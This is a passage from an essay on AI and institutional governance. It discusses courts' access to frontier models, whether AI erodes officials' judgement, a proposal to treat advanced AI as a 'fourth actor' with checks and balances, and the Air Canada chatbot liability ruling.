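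Enforcers also need models as good as those of the companies they investigate. Hadshar recommends that courts, legislators and investigative journalists have access to frontier AI, so that the executive is not the only branch of government that has it. 80,000 Hours suggests giving Congress and auditors access to the best systems when those systems are too dangerous to release widely. But only a few companies make such systems, and a judge who uses a developer's model to search that developer's records has to trust the company she is investigating. She should instead use a competitor's model or one that the court can run on its own computers.

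### When officials stop exercising judgement

Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, think AI damages institutions even when nobody intends to abuse it. In their draft essay *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they argue that AI erodes expertise because people who hand over skilled work lose the skill. They also argue that it cuts decision-making short, including the moments when someone stops to think or disagrees, and isolates people who would otherwise learn to trust one another by working together.

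Keeping people in their jobs may not be enough to preserve their ability to refuse. An official who has spent years approving a program's recommendations may no longer be able to tell when one is unlawful. She may also know her colleagues less well and so be less sure that they would support her if she objected. Robodebt fits the view that automation removes the point at which someone might have refused to continue.

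Hartzog and Silbey go further and call current AI "a death sentence for civic institutions". This seems too strong, because the harm they describe comes from letting AI make judgements, and a court that uses AI only to search for documents still makes its own. Curl and colleagues, who also want human judges to keep deciding cases, think AI's effects depend heavily on how institutions respond. They mention an early report that AI is helping Brazil's courts resolve cases faster, though speed is weak evidence that the decisions are good. Institutions could also protect their officials' skills, for example by having them decide a random share of cases without AI and comparing the results.

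### AI as a fourth actor

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that the law is wrong to treat all AI as a tool or a product. It proposes treating some advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, because they already screen job applicants, decide on loans and control what information people see, with little human involvement. It doesn't claim that these systems are conscious or should count as persons. The paper considers five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) and proposes a federal arrangement, with several centres of authority, in which each of the four actors can check the others.

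When a welfare agency, its software supplier and an AI model all contribute to a decision, each person involved can say that someone else made it. Asking how much power the model has would at least make this visible, and could help legislators notice a transfer of power that no single law covers.

Checks and balances need actors that are independent of each other. James Madison wrote in *The Federalist 51* (1788) that each branch of government should have a will of its own and as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. An enterprise can retrain its AI model or switch it off, so the model can hardly act as a check on the enterprise.

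Companies might also use the idea of legal duties for AI systems to avoid responsibility. Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about discounted fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. If legislators place duties on AI systems, they should keep the owner liable for every breach, because the owner has the money and can change the system.
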